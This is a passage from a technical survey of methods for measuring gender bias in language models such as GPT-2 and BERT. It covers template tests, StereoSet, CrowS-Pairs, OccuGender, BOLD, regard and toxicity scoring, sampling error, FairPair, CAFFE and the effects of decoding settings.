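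A sentence with two blanks probably does not give the right base rate. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. In a real collection of sentences, the overall share of "he" is an average over all traits, so traits that lean male must be balanced by others that lean female. BERT's probabilities do not have to balance in this way. The most likely explanation for the high percentages is that the correction left some of the model's general male lean in place.

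Kurita and colleagues also checked the score against a pronoun-resolution system built on BERT. The system was more likely to fail to link a female pronoun to anyone in the text when the text's topics leaned more strongly male. The correlation coefficient was only 0.207, although they describe the correlation as high.

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can't use later words to fill a blank at the start of a sentence. A researcher can make a similar correction by replacing the job with a neutral word, for example comparing "The nurse said that" with "The person said that". The result depends on the neutral word, since "person", "worker" and "employee" may lead to different pronoun probabilities.

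Researchers still use the original correction for masked models, for instance in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025). *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package of bias measures, includes it along with a version for more than two groups. That version takes the variance of the corrected log-probabilities across groups, so it is zero if the context changes every group's probability by the same factor.

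### The professions test

The best-known occupation-first test of GPT-2 comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the pronoun that fits it:

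y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

In their example, the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and assigns "she" 22.4%. Dividing the first by the second gives y = 0.14, so "she" is about seven times as likely as "he". A value of 1 would mean the two words were equally likely.

Vig and colleagues then replaced the profession with a gendered word of the opposite stereotype. After "The man said that", "he" has 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y rises to 13.1. They call the proportional change the total effect:

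Total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They needed this quantity to find out which parts of the network carry gender information, but it is less suitable as a bias score. If "nurse" had no association with gender, y would be 1 for the original prompt, but the total effect would still be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1. The total effect also grows if a model gets better at following "man" with "he", which is ordinary English unrelated to nurses.

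This complicates comparisons between models. The average total effect was 112 for the smallest of the four standard GPT-2 models, 116 and 97 for the two middle sizes, and 225 for the largest. The largest model may have stronger stereotypes, or it may follow "man" with "he" more reliably. An average of ratios can also depend heavily on a few extreme prompts. Vig and colleagues measured an effect of 0.12 in an untrained GPT-2, which is easier to interpret because it shows the effect comes from training.

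The ratios seem to pick up stereotypes to some extent. Professions that crowdworkers rated as more strongly gendered tended to have larger total effects, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 across models (on a logarithmic scale). *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) used the same ratio and templates on the smallest GPT-2 with 299 professions, for a total of 5,083 sentences.

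Vig and colleagues also tried "they" as a gender-neutral pronoun. In a compressed version of GPT-2, the probability of "they" after "The X said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2% across professions, while that of "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. Even the low figures for "they" may overstate how often GPT-2 uses it for one person, because in a sentence like "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", the word can refer to the accountant's clients.

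### Whole sentences: StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Researchers can also compare the probabilities of complete sentences. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) provides a dataset for this. US crowdworkers wrote sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", "soft" is the stereotype, "determined" the anti-stereotype and "fish" an unrelated word. Five other workers checked each item, and it stayed in the dataset if at least three agreed on the labels. Of the 16,995 items, 2,022 are about gender, and the rest are about professions, race and religion.

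To score GPT-2, Nadeem and colleagues insert each word into the blank and calculate the average log-probability per token of the full sentence:

Score = (1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

They summarise the comparisons with three numbers. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which the stereotype beats the anti-stereotype, so the ideal is 50. A combined score, icat, puts them together:

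icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

On single-sentence items across all four subjects, the smallest GPT-2 had an lms of 91.0 and an ss of 60.4, for an icat of about 72. A larger version had a slightly higher lms of 91.8, but its ss of 63.9 lowered its icat to 66.2.

The combined score, icat, can give very different models the same result. A model that always ranks meaningful options first but picks the stereotype 75% of the time scores 100 × 25 / 50 = 50, the same as a model that chooses at random. The stereotype score also counts only which option the model gives the higher probability, regardless of how large the difference is.

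StereoSet also doesn't swap the gendered word, which is a more basic problem for measuring gender bias. The sentence above is about girls whichever word fills the blank. If the model gives "soft" a higher probability than "determined", the reason may be that "soft" is more common after "tend to be more", and it might be more probable for boys too. To check this, a researcher could turn the item into a matched pair by also scoring "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls" and comparing the gap between the two words' probabilities in each sentence.

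Half of StereoSet consists of two-sentence items, in which the model has to choose a follow-up sentence. GPT-2's own probabilities did poorly on these items, with a language modeling score (lms) of 61.5, where chance is 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on GPT-2's internal representations, using 9.5 million sentence pairs from Wikipedia. With this classifier, the smallest GPT-2 had a stereotype score of 52.3, much closer to parity (50) than its 60.4 on single sentences. But this half of the test then doesn't measure GPT-2's next-token probabilities, so an overall StereoSet score for GPT-2 averages two different kinds of measurement. Researchers still use StereoSet with GPT-2, for example in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026).

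CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of 1,508 sentence pairs on nine kinds of bias, swaps the group and keeps the rest of the sentence. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, give the example "John was bad at saving money", which the dataset pairs with the same claim about a woman. The standard score for masked models hides each shared word in turn, finds its probability given all the others, and adds the logarithms:

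Score(S) = Σ ln p(u | all other words of S), over the words u that both sentences share

Each sentence's score leaves out the words that name the group, such as "John" and "Mary", because their frequencies differ for reasons unrelated to saving money. The dataset's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher.

GPT-2 can't use the words after a blank, so this score isn't available for it. The obvious substitute is the ordinary log-probability of each sentence, but that brings the base rate back in. For "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the gap between the sentences is

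ln [p(He) / p(She)] + ln [p(is a | He) / p(is a | She)] + ln [p(doctor | He is a) / p(doctor | She is a)]

The last term is Lu and colleagues' gap of 0.05. If "He" is twice as likely as "She" to start a sentence and "is a" is equally likely after both, the first term is ln 2 = 0.69 and the total is 0.74. For "nurse" the total is 0.69 − 0.02 = 0.67, so "He is a nurse" is more likely than "She is a nurse" even though "nurse" is slightly more likely after "She is a".

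Leaving out the pronoun's own probability solves the problem when the pronoun comes early, but not when it comes at the end. In "The nurse finished the shift and so did he", every word before "he" has the same probability as in the "she" version, and hardly anything follows the pronoun, so the only difference left is the probability of the pronoun itself. With a left-to-right model, the position of the gendered word therefore determines whether a sentence pair is a gender-first or an occupation-first test, and a dataset of free-form sentences will contain both kinds.

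### OccuGender

Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, tried to avoid several of these problems with a test called OccuGender. Its current version covers open models from 2023 and 2024. They set five criteria for a good test:

1. Templates and stereotypes should be independent, so OccuGender puts every job into every template.
2. Labels should be objective. OccuGender uses US employment statistics from 2021 to choose 20 jobs held mostly by men and 20 held mostly by women.
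3. The model should predict gender from the job, because there are fewer ways to express a gender than a stereotype.
4. The test should cover both explicit bias (stating a stereotype) and implicit bias (writing as if it were true).
5. It should allow for non-binary people.

The first criterion is needed because people who write test sentences often put clues into them. Chen and colleagues point to a StereoSet sentence that begins "She was confident" and mentions a "boys club". If a model continues it with "herself", the cause may be the word "She" rather than a stereotype about confidence. When each job appears in the same 50 templates, such clues can't favour one job over another.

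Half of the templates ask for a gender outright, for instance by telling the model to picture a plumber and give the plumber's gender in one word. The other half begin a remark about meeting a plumber and leave the model to choose a pronoun. For each gender, the score adds up the probabilities of all the listed answers. If an answer has several tokens, the score multiplies their probabilities:

P(gender) = Σ over answers of [ p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … ]

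Chen and colleagues then rescale the totals for male, female and "diverse" to sum to 1. The "diverse" category includes "they", so it covers non-binary people as well as people of unknown gender. Here are four of the ten models on the explicit prompts, with the actual workforce for comparison:

| | Male share in male-dominated jobs | Female share in female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.4% | 54.4% |
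| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 88.5% | 80.7% |
| US workers, 2021 | 94.4% | 89.2% |

Instruction training raised the female share in female-dominated jobs for four of the five model families, but not for Gemma 2. The shares also depended on the type of prompt. For male-dominated jobs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a male share of 96.2% on explicit prompts but 80.8% on implicit ones.

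Chen and colleagues deliberately don't say which pronoun shares would be right. The goal might be equal shares of "he" and "she" in one setting and "they" in another. The models do badly by either standard, but most of their shares are no more uneven than the gender split in the workforce.

They call the result a causal effect of the job on the predicted gender. Pairing every job with every template justifies this for the templates they used, which they generated with ChatGPT, but doesn't guarantee the same result with others. In early trials, they noticed that phrases in the active voice, such as "gave me suggestions", pushed models towards "he" whatever the job. Using 50 templates averages over such effects but doesn't remove them.

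### Rewording the template

A lean towards "he" in the active voice would matter little if rewording changed the scores only slightly. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this with RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT. They applied Kurita and colleagues' base-rate correction to sentences that link a person to a trait, and calculated the share of traits that leaned male:

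| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "… is …" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "… was …" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "… can be described as …" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing "is" to "was" switches the model from mostly associating traits with women to mostly associating them with men. In every row, the figures for positive and negative traits are close, so the wording affects the associations far more than whether a trait is good or bad. The correction was meant to remove this kind of overall lean toward one gender, since its baseline uses the same wording with the trait blanked out.

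Seshadri and colleagues ask only that a template's new wording convey something similar, but "was" is arguably not a true paraphrase. The past tense is typical of biographies and novels, which may have their own balance of men and women. This means that a single template measures the association in only one kind of sentence, so a researcher who wants to describe the model in general needs many templates.

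In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that small edits to test sentences can also change which of two models looks more biased. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time. They counted how often a model changed its answer about whom such a pronoun refers to when "he" became "she". SpanBERT looked less biased than a small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when they added an irrelevant clause after "client", such as "who just returned from the beach". In a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, negating the verbs moved one model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank. Neither test uses next-token probabilities, so these results don't show how large the effect would be for GPT-2.

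Single words can affect the result as much as whole templates. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya took 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and rephrased the stereotype in several ways, such as changing "bad at saving money" to "bad at pinching pennies". They then checked whether the same member of the pair still had the higher score. Depending on the model, it did in all the paraphrases in 57% to 75% of cases. For gender, the range was 38% to 71%.

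The verdicts change so easily because most of the gaps are small, between −0.25 and 0.25. In a pair about race, one model's gap was 0.02 with "attacked", 0.06 with "assaulted" and −0.13 with "ambushed". A score based only on the sign of the gap counts each of these as a full point for one side. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya suggest treating gaps within that range as ties and reporting the size of the gap, which would make the results more stable with almost no extra work.

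### Long words and missing synonyms

Many job titles take more than one token, and researchers handle them in different ways:

| Source | Treatment of items with several tokens |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Leave out occupations of several words |
| Vig and colleagues | Leave out professions that GPT-2 splits; average the log-probabilities of longer continuations |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Average the log-probability per token |
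| Chen and colleagues | Multiply the token probabilities |

Leaving jobs out is simple, but the omitted jobs may not be typical of the rest. Lu and colleagues' rule removes "police officer", "air traffic controller" and "flight attendant", the last of which had one of the strongest female leans in their coreference test.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the true probability of the whole phrase, but longer phrases usually have lower probabilities, whatever they mean. Averaging the log-probabilities is meant to correct for length but can overcorrect. For example, "software engineer" had a probability of 0.006 (0.01 × 0.6) earlier. If "nurse" has a probability of 0.02 after the same prompt, it is more than three times as likely, yet its average log-probability is lower (−3.91, compared with −2.56 for "software engineer"). Averaging raises the score of any phrase whose later tokens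 are easy to guess. The effect is weaker over a whole sentence, because the sentences in a StereoSet item share most of their tokens, but it can still decide a close comparison.

Length matters less when the researcher compares the same phrase in two contexts, such as "software engineer" after "He works as a" and after "She works as a", because the phrase has the same number of tokens in both. It matters a good deal when the researcher compares different words, as in StereoSet, or group names that split into different numbers of tokens.

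Synonyms cause errors even when each word is a single token. Suppose that after "He is a" a model gives "doctor" and "physician" a probability of 0.010 each, and that after "She is a" it gives "doctor" 0.015 and "physician" 0.005. The total for the profession is 0.020 after both prompts. A test that uses only "doctor" shows a female lean, with a log-probability gap of 0.41, and one that uses only "physician" shows a male lean of 0.69. The model has different word choices for men and women but no overall association between the profession and gender.

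Chen and colleagues argue that occupation-first tests have less trouble here because they only need a list of gendered words. But the choice of words affects the result. Lum and colleagues' list includes "boy" and "masculinities" but not "man", and "girl" but not "woman".

### Access to the probabilities

All of these calculations require the model's token probabilities. Anyone can read them from GPT-2 or from the open models in OccuGender. A company that offers a model only through an online service may return the probabilities of just a few top tokens, or none at all. A short list would probably include "she" after "The nurse said that", but almost certainly not "doctor" after "He is a", where "doctor" has a probability of 0.00006 in Lu and colleagues' example.

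Without access to the model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling many continuations and counting, if the service lets them sample without temperature or top-k settings that change the probabilities. The number of samples needed depends on how rare the word is. Estimating the 22.4% probability of "she" with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 350 samples. Estimating the 0.00006 probability of "doctor" with the same relative precision takes about 1.7 million, and detecting the 5% difference in that probability between "He is a" and "She is a" would take more than 50 million samples of each prompt.

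## How are gendered differences measured in generated text?

A next-token probability shows how likely GPT-2 is to call a woman a nurse, but not whether the rest of the paragraph flatters or insults her. To find that out, researchers generate text and score it:

1. Write a prompt and swap its gendered word, as in "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as".
2. Sample many continuations of both prompts with the same decoding rule.
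3. Score each continuation, usually with a classifier (a separate program that sorts or rates texts).
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for a model to continue. Five are about occupations, such as "XYZ earned money by", and five are about respect, such as "XYZ was described as". They replaced XYZ with "The man", "The woman" or another group, and sampled 500 continuations for each group and type of opening. The procedure is still in use. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) scores continuations for sentiment, toxicity and regard, and subtracts the female score from the male score.

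### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's language is. Many studies measure it with VADER, a program that looks up each word's emotional value in a list, adjusts the total with rules about context, and gives the text a score from −1 to 1.

A toxic text is abusive, disrespectful or otherwise harmful. Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments that people have labelled. Two common classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, give each text a score between 0 and 1.

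Neither score depends on who the text is about. Akyürek and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 continues a prompt about a bride with text in which she is raped. Detoxify scores this text 0.98, although the text doesn't insult her. In another example, a prompt about "the ladies" leads to a remark that some man is a fool, which scores 0.88 and counts towards the female total.

Sheng and colleagues designed regard, which rates how a text presents the group, to deal with this problem. It can differ from sentiment:

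| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |

The difference between sentiment and regard matters most for jobs, because people describe even disreputable jobs in neutral words. Two sentiment programs rated a sentence about working as a pimp for 15 years as neutral. When people rated a sample of generated texts for both sentiment and regard, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for the respect prompts but 0.70 for the occupation prompts. VADER's scores matched the human regard ratings less well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.54 respectively.

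To score regard automatically, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 texts. It was right about 79% of the time on a test set of 30. With so few test texts, its true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%. Later studies have nevertheless used it widely.

According to this classifier, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men after the respect prompts and more negatively about women after the occupation prompts, where "prostitute" was a frequent continuation. These two gaps would partly cancel out in an average over all ten openings.

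### Gender polarity and BOLD

Gender polarity measures whether a text is about a man or a woman, so it suits prompts that name no gender. It comes from *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 23,679 prompts, including 10,195 about professions, taken from the openings of English Wikipedia sentences.

The simplest version counts male words such as "he" and "boy" and female words such as "she" and "girl", and labels the text by the larger count. Another version also picks up words with an indirect link to gender. It takes each word's embedding w and calculates how closely it points in the direction from "he" to "she":

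b = (w · g) / (|w| × |g|), where g = embedding of "she" − embedding of "he"

A value near 1 means that the word is female-leaning, and a value near −1 that it is male-leaning. Most words in a text are close to 0, so a plain average would make almost every text look neutral. Dhamala and colleagues instead use either the most extreme value in the text or a weighted average:

Weighted average = Σ sgn(bᵢ) × bᵢ² / Σ |bᵢ|

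Suppose a text has five words with values of 0.6, 0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0. Their plain average is 0.12, but the weighted average is 0.36 / 0.70 = 0.51. The cut-off for a female text is 0.25, so only the weighted average (or the extreme value, 0.6) identifies the text as female.

Here are the numbers of male and female texts by the extreme-value method, with the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison:

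| Professions | Wikipedia, male/female | GPT-2, male/female |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 145/101 | 338/156 |
| Science and technology | 66/10 | 146/19 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 29/36 | 102/45 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 11/31 | 43/68 |

GPT-2's texts lean more male than Wikipedia's in all four groups. In healthcare, where Wikipedia's texts lean female, this brings them closer to parity. Some of the ratios are very imprecise, since only 6.57% of all texts had a gender label and Wikipedia's science group had just ten texts labeled female.

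BOLD compares sentiment, toxicity and regard in text generated from 3,204 prompts about male and female American actors, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". The prompts are not matched pairs. Each comes from a different Wikipedia sentence about a different person, so a gap between men and women may come from something other than gender. The original sentences already differ in regard, which was positive in 37.8% of those about men and 31.1% of those about women.

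GPT-2's texts had negative regard for 27.9% of the male prompts and 33.0% of the female ones. In the Wikipedia texts and those from the other models, negative regard was slightly more common for men. Negative sentiment was also more common for men across all the texts combined (6.9% for men and 4.7% for women).

Dhamala and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label samples of the texts. The gender polarity labels matched the crowdworkers' in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the version. Sentiment and toxicity labels matched in about 80%, mostly due to neutral texts. The crowdworkers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels, and the toxicity classifier missed a third of the texts they considered toxic. Such errors make real gaps between men and women look smaller if they are equally common for both, but can create a gap where none exists if they are more common for one.

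### Comparing whole distributions

Two sets of sentiment scores can have the same average and still be very different. Suppose two continuations of a male prompt score 0 and 1, and two continuations of the female version both score 0.5. The averages are equal, but the model writes one very negative and one very positive text about the man and two neutral ones about the woman.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, therefore compare the full distributions. They use the Wasserstein-1 distance:

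W₁ = average over τ from 0 to 1 of | p(S(x) > τ) − p(S(x̃) > τ) |

Here x is the prompt, x̃ is its swapped version, S is the sentiment score of a sampled continuation, and τ is the cut-off above which a text counts as positive. In the example, half of the male texts and all of the female texts count as positive at any cut-off below 0.5. At any cut-off from 0.5 up to 1, half of the male texts and none of the female texts count as positive. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so W₁ = 0.5.

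W₁ is also the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. Here, the 0 has to move up by 0.5 and the 1 down by 0.5. If the two sets differ only by a constant shift, W₁ is the absolute difference between their averages. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which group has the better scores.

Huang and colleagues calculated W₁ between 1,000 GPT-2 continuations of a prompt about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 continuations of the same prompt about an accountant. The distance was 0.13, and the texts about the baker were more positive.

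They build two metrics from this distance. The individual fairness metric compares the versions of each template and then averages over the M templates:

I.F. = 2 / (M × |A| × (|A| − 1)) × Σₘ Σ W₁(P(xᵐ), P(x̃ᵐ))

A is the set of values to compare, P is the distribution of scores for a prompt, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of values. If A contains just "male" and "female", there is one pair per template and the fraction in front is 1/M.

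The group fairness metric first pools all templates. It then measures how far each group's distribution Pᵃ lies from the distribution P* of all texts together:

G.F. = (1 / |A|) × Σₐ W₁(Pᵃ, P*)

Despite their names, both metrics are higher when the model is less fair. They can also disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| Template | All scores for the male version | All scores for the female version |
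|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The individual metric is 0.4 because the two versions of each template differ by 0.4. The group metric is 0 because, for both genders, half of the pooled scores are 0.8 and half are 0.4. Pooling could similarly hide gaps in GPT-2's results, which are opposite on respect and occupation prompts.

The scales also differ. With two groups of equal size, P* lies halfway between the male and female distributions, so the group metric is half the distance between them. A group score of 0.05 therefore means the two distributions are 0.1 apart.

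Huang and colleagues varied countries, occupations and first names in their main tests, rather than swapping "he" and "she". They used 17 male and 17 female names. If the individual metric treats every name as a separate value, 272 of the 561 pairs compare two names of the same gender, so the result also includes differences unrelated to gender.

A model can also get a perfect score by ignoring the swapped word. Huang and colleagues trained models to generate text with more similar sentiment across prompts, and found that this made the text less relevant. In a model trained on news, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation in the prompt fell from 9.9% to 1.8% under the strongest setting.

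### Sampling error

Two samples of text will differ even if they come from the same prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue "The engineer said that" with a man or a woman, and a researcher samples 30 continuations. The gap between the male and female shares then has a standard deviation of 1/√30, or about 0.18, so a result of 18 men and 12 women, a gap of 0.2, would be ordinary.

This is especially a problem for scores that ignore the direction of the gap. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so it would be roughly 0.15 for a model with no bias. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce it. With 100 such prompts, a signed average would be close to zero, but the average absolute gap would still be about 0.15. Only more continuations per prompt can reduce it, and it falls slowly, to about 0.025 with 1,000 continuations per prompt.

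The Wasserstein-1 distance has the same problem because it can't be negative. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 30 from the same distribution are on average about 0.08 apart. With 1,000 continuations each, as Huang and colleagues used, the average is about 0.014, so their distance of 0.13 between "baker" and "accountant" is far too large to be due to chance.

Sheng and colleagues' 500 continuations per group are enough to detect large gaps but not small ones. If 30% of the texts about each gender have negative regard, the gap between the two samples has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

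Rare outcomes need many more samples. If 1% of texts are toxic, 1,000 continuations of each prompt will include about 10 toxic ones. Even with no true difference between the prompts, one count would be at least 1.5 times the other in more than a third of such experiments. In BOLD, fewer than 0.5% of texts were toxic. At 0.5%, the 3,204 gender prompts would produce about 16 toxic texts per model, which is too few to compare men and women.

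Some studies instead count how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, a measure that Gallegos and colleagues list as toxicity probability. This makes rare toxicity easier to detect but can shrink the gap between groups when toxicity is common. If 10% of texts about men and 20% of texts about women are toxic, the toxicity probability is 93% for men and 99.6% for women.

### Bias in the scoring classifiers

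A classifier may score the same statement differently when it is about a man than when it is about a woman. The researcher would then find a gap even if the language model wrote the same text about both. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found systematic race and gender bias across more than 200 sentiment systems.

In *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, Demchak, Guan and colleagues tested the kind of classifiers used to score BOLD. They found that changing the group named in a text changed the predictions. They confirmed that the group words were responsible by estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction.

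Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, scored both sentences in every CrowS-Pairs pair. They found no significant gap in sentiment, toxicity or regard over the whole dataset, but large gaps in some categories. For example, sentences with "overweight" or "obese" had higher toxicity scores than the same sentences about thin people, and "poor" lowered VADER's sentiment score much more than "rich" raised it.

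Gender polarity was the only score with a reliable overall gap. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is biased. Their interpretation is doubtful for the gender pairs, because a score that detects whether a text is about a man or a woman should change when "he" becomes "she".

To reduce the problem, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" before scoring text for BOLD, although other gendered words could remain. Huang and colleagues used three sentiment classifiers, one of which only counts positive and negative opinion words and so can't react to gender directly. This classifier is cruder than the others, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.75 and 0.79. Many researchers rely on earlier validation. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a method for testing fairness in specific uses, compares sentiment across swapped prompts but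 treats formal validation of its classifiers as out of scope, adding only a manual check of the outputs with the highest and lowest scores.

### FairPair

Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, address both classifier bias and sampling error. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample continuations of a prompt about John, such as "John is a man working as a counselor".
2. Sample continuations of the same prompt about Jane.
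3. Rewrite John's continuations so that they are about Jane.
4. Compare John's rewritten texts with Jane's own.

Every text given to the classifier is now about Jane, so the original name can't bias its score. If the model wrote "He is an excellent listener" for John and "She is an excellent listener" for Jane, the texts become identical after step 3 and the difference is zero.

The method then compares the difference between the two sets with the variation inside each set. If Φ is the difference between two texts, for instance in their sentiment scores, then

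B = average Φ between one of John's rewritten texts and one of Jane's texts

V = average Φ between two texts from the same set

F = B² / (V for John × V for Jane)

F is close to 1 if John's and Jane's texts differ from each other no more than texts within the same set do. A higher value suggests a difference that sampling doesn't explain.

Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tested six models, using VADER for sentiment and also a simple measure of how many words two texts share. Smaller models had F values close to 1:

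| Model | F, shared words | F, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| InstructGPT | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The reported differences between John and Jane are statistically significant for all models except GPT-2. GPT-2's texts vary a lot for any given prompt, which makes a difference between the two names harder to detect. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't mean that GPT-2 has weaker gendered associations than InstructGPT.

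It is also easy to underestimate the difference that a value of F represents. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, F is only about 1.13 when Jane's scores are higher by half a standard deviation, and 1.02 when they are higher by a fifth.

F also doesn't show how the texts differ, so Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues looked at common phrases in the texts from LLaMA and InstructGPT. John's texts had more about professional ability, finance and technology, while Jane's had more about family, hobbies and being kind or caring. A sentiment score would probably miss much of this, because "designs buildings" and "loves movies" can be equally positive.

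The method depends on accurate rewriting. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite the texts and rejected rewrites that changed too much. By their automatic checks, at least 97.8% of rewrites succeeded for every model, but these checks can miss a wrong pronoun. V covers only the variation from repeated sampling, not the effect of rewording the prompt.

### CAFFE

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) treats fairness evaluation as a form of software testing. Its framework, CAFFE, requires the tester to record the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the score needed to pass. This makes a test easier to repeat, since papers often leave out some of these details.

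CAFFE also uses more varied prompts than a fixed template does. Parziale and colleagues reduced each CrowS-Pairs item to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity in gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini then wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each item and each purpose, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation. Twelve pairs were usually enough, because further prompts added little new vocabulary.

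The test measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. A pair fails if its similarity is below a threshold, set at 0.9 in the main experiments. The result depends heavily on how similarity is calculated. With latent semantic analysis, a method based on which words tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests. With a measure based on BERT embeddings, it failed at most 6.3%.

Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. That is a weak reason, since a measure that flagged every pair would rank first by that criterion. Under latent semantic analysis, GPT-4o mini failed 83% of the gender tests, Mistral-7B 92% and Llama-2-7B 95%.

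These figures are probably a poor measure of how unfair the models are. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much two answers to the same prompt differ, which FairPair's V measures. Some differences are also appropriate, since a good answer about the experiences of gay men should differ from one about straight men. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers aren't always unfair, and leave the final judgement to the tester.

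### Text length, scoring tools and prompts

Akyürek and colleagues tested how much a single model's result depends on the details of the procedure. They sampled 20 continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 and divided the average score for female prompts by the average for male ones. A toxicity ratio above 1 means the texts from female prompts were more toxic on average.

They used the BOLD gender prompts and another set called HONEST, which consists of short templates such as "The woman is the most". The toxicity ratio depended on how many tokens GPT-2 added:

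| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| HONEST | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With BOLD, female prompts led to 43% more toxicity than male prompts when the model generated 50 tokens, but there was almost no gap at 10 tokens. One reason may be that Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt together with the continuation. A BOLD prompt has six to nine words, so it makes up about half of the scored text when the continuation has only 10 tokens.

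On the same prompts, by contrast, the regard ratio fell slowly as the texts got longer, and the sentiment ratio hardly changed.

Two sentiment tools gave opposite results. VADER gave a ratio of 1.03, slightly in favour of women, and a classifier based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) gave 0.94, slightly in favour of men. This disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ratios are close to 1 and the DistilBERT model may not measure sentiment well. It was trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with no sentiment labels.

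For GPT-2, all ten toxicity ratios in the table are above 1, so the choice of prompts changes the size of the gap but not its direction. For GPT-3, however, Akyürek and colleagues found that the direction could reverse between prompt sets. With 10 new tokens and a temperature of 1, the ratio based on Perspective API scores was 0.85 on BOLD and 1.30 on HONEST.

The ratio also depends on which of the 20 continuations of each BOLD prompt the researcher counts. For GPT-2 at 10 tokens, it is 1.14 with only the most toxic continuation and 1.03 with the five most toxic.

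### Decoding

Changing the decoding method or settings can reverse the result for GPT-2 as well. With 10 new tokens, Akyürek and colleagues found more toxicity for male prompts at a temperature of 0.6 and more for female prompts at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding, which gives only one continuation per prompt, gave much higher female-to-male toxicity ratios. With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and then picks the most likely, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on the number of candidates and the length of the text.

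Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues studied this more systematically in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, using the smallest GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. They varied the temperature, top-k and top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They sampled 100 continuations of each prompt for every setting.

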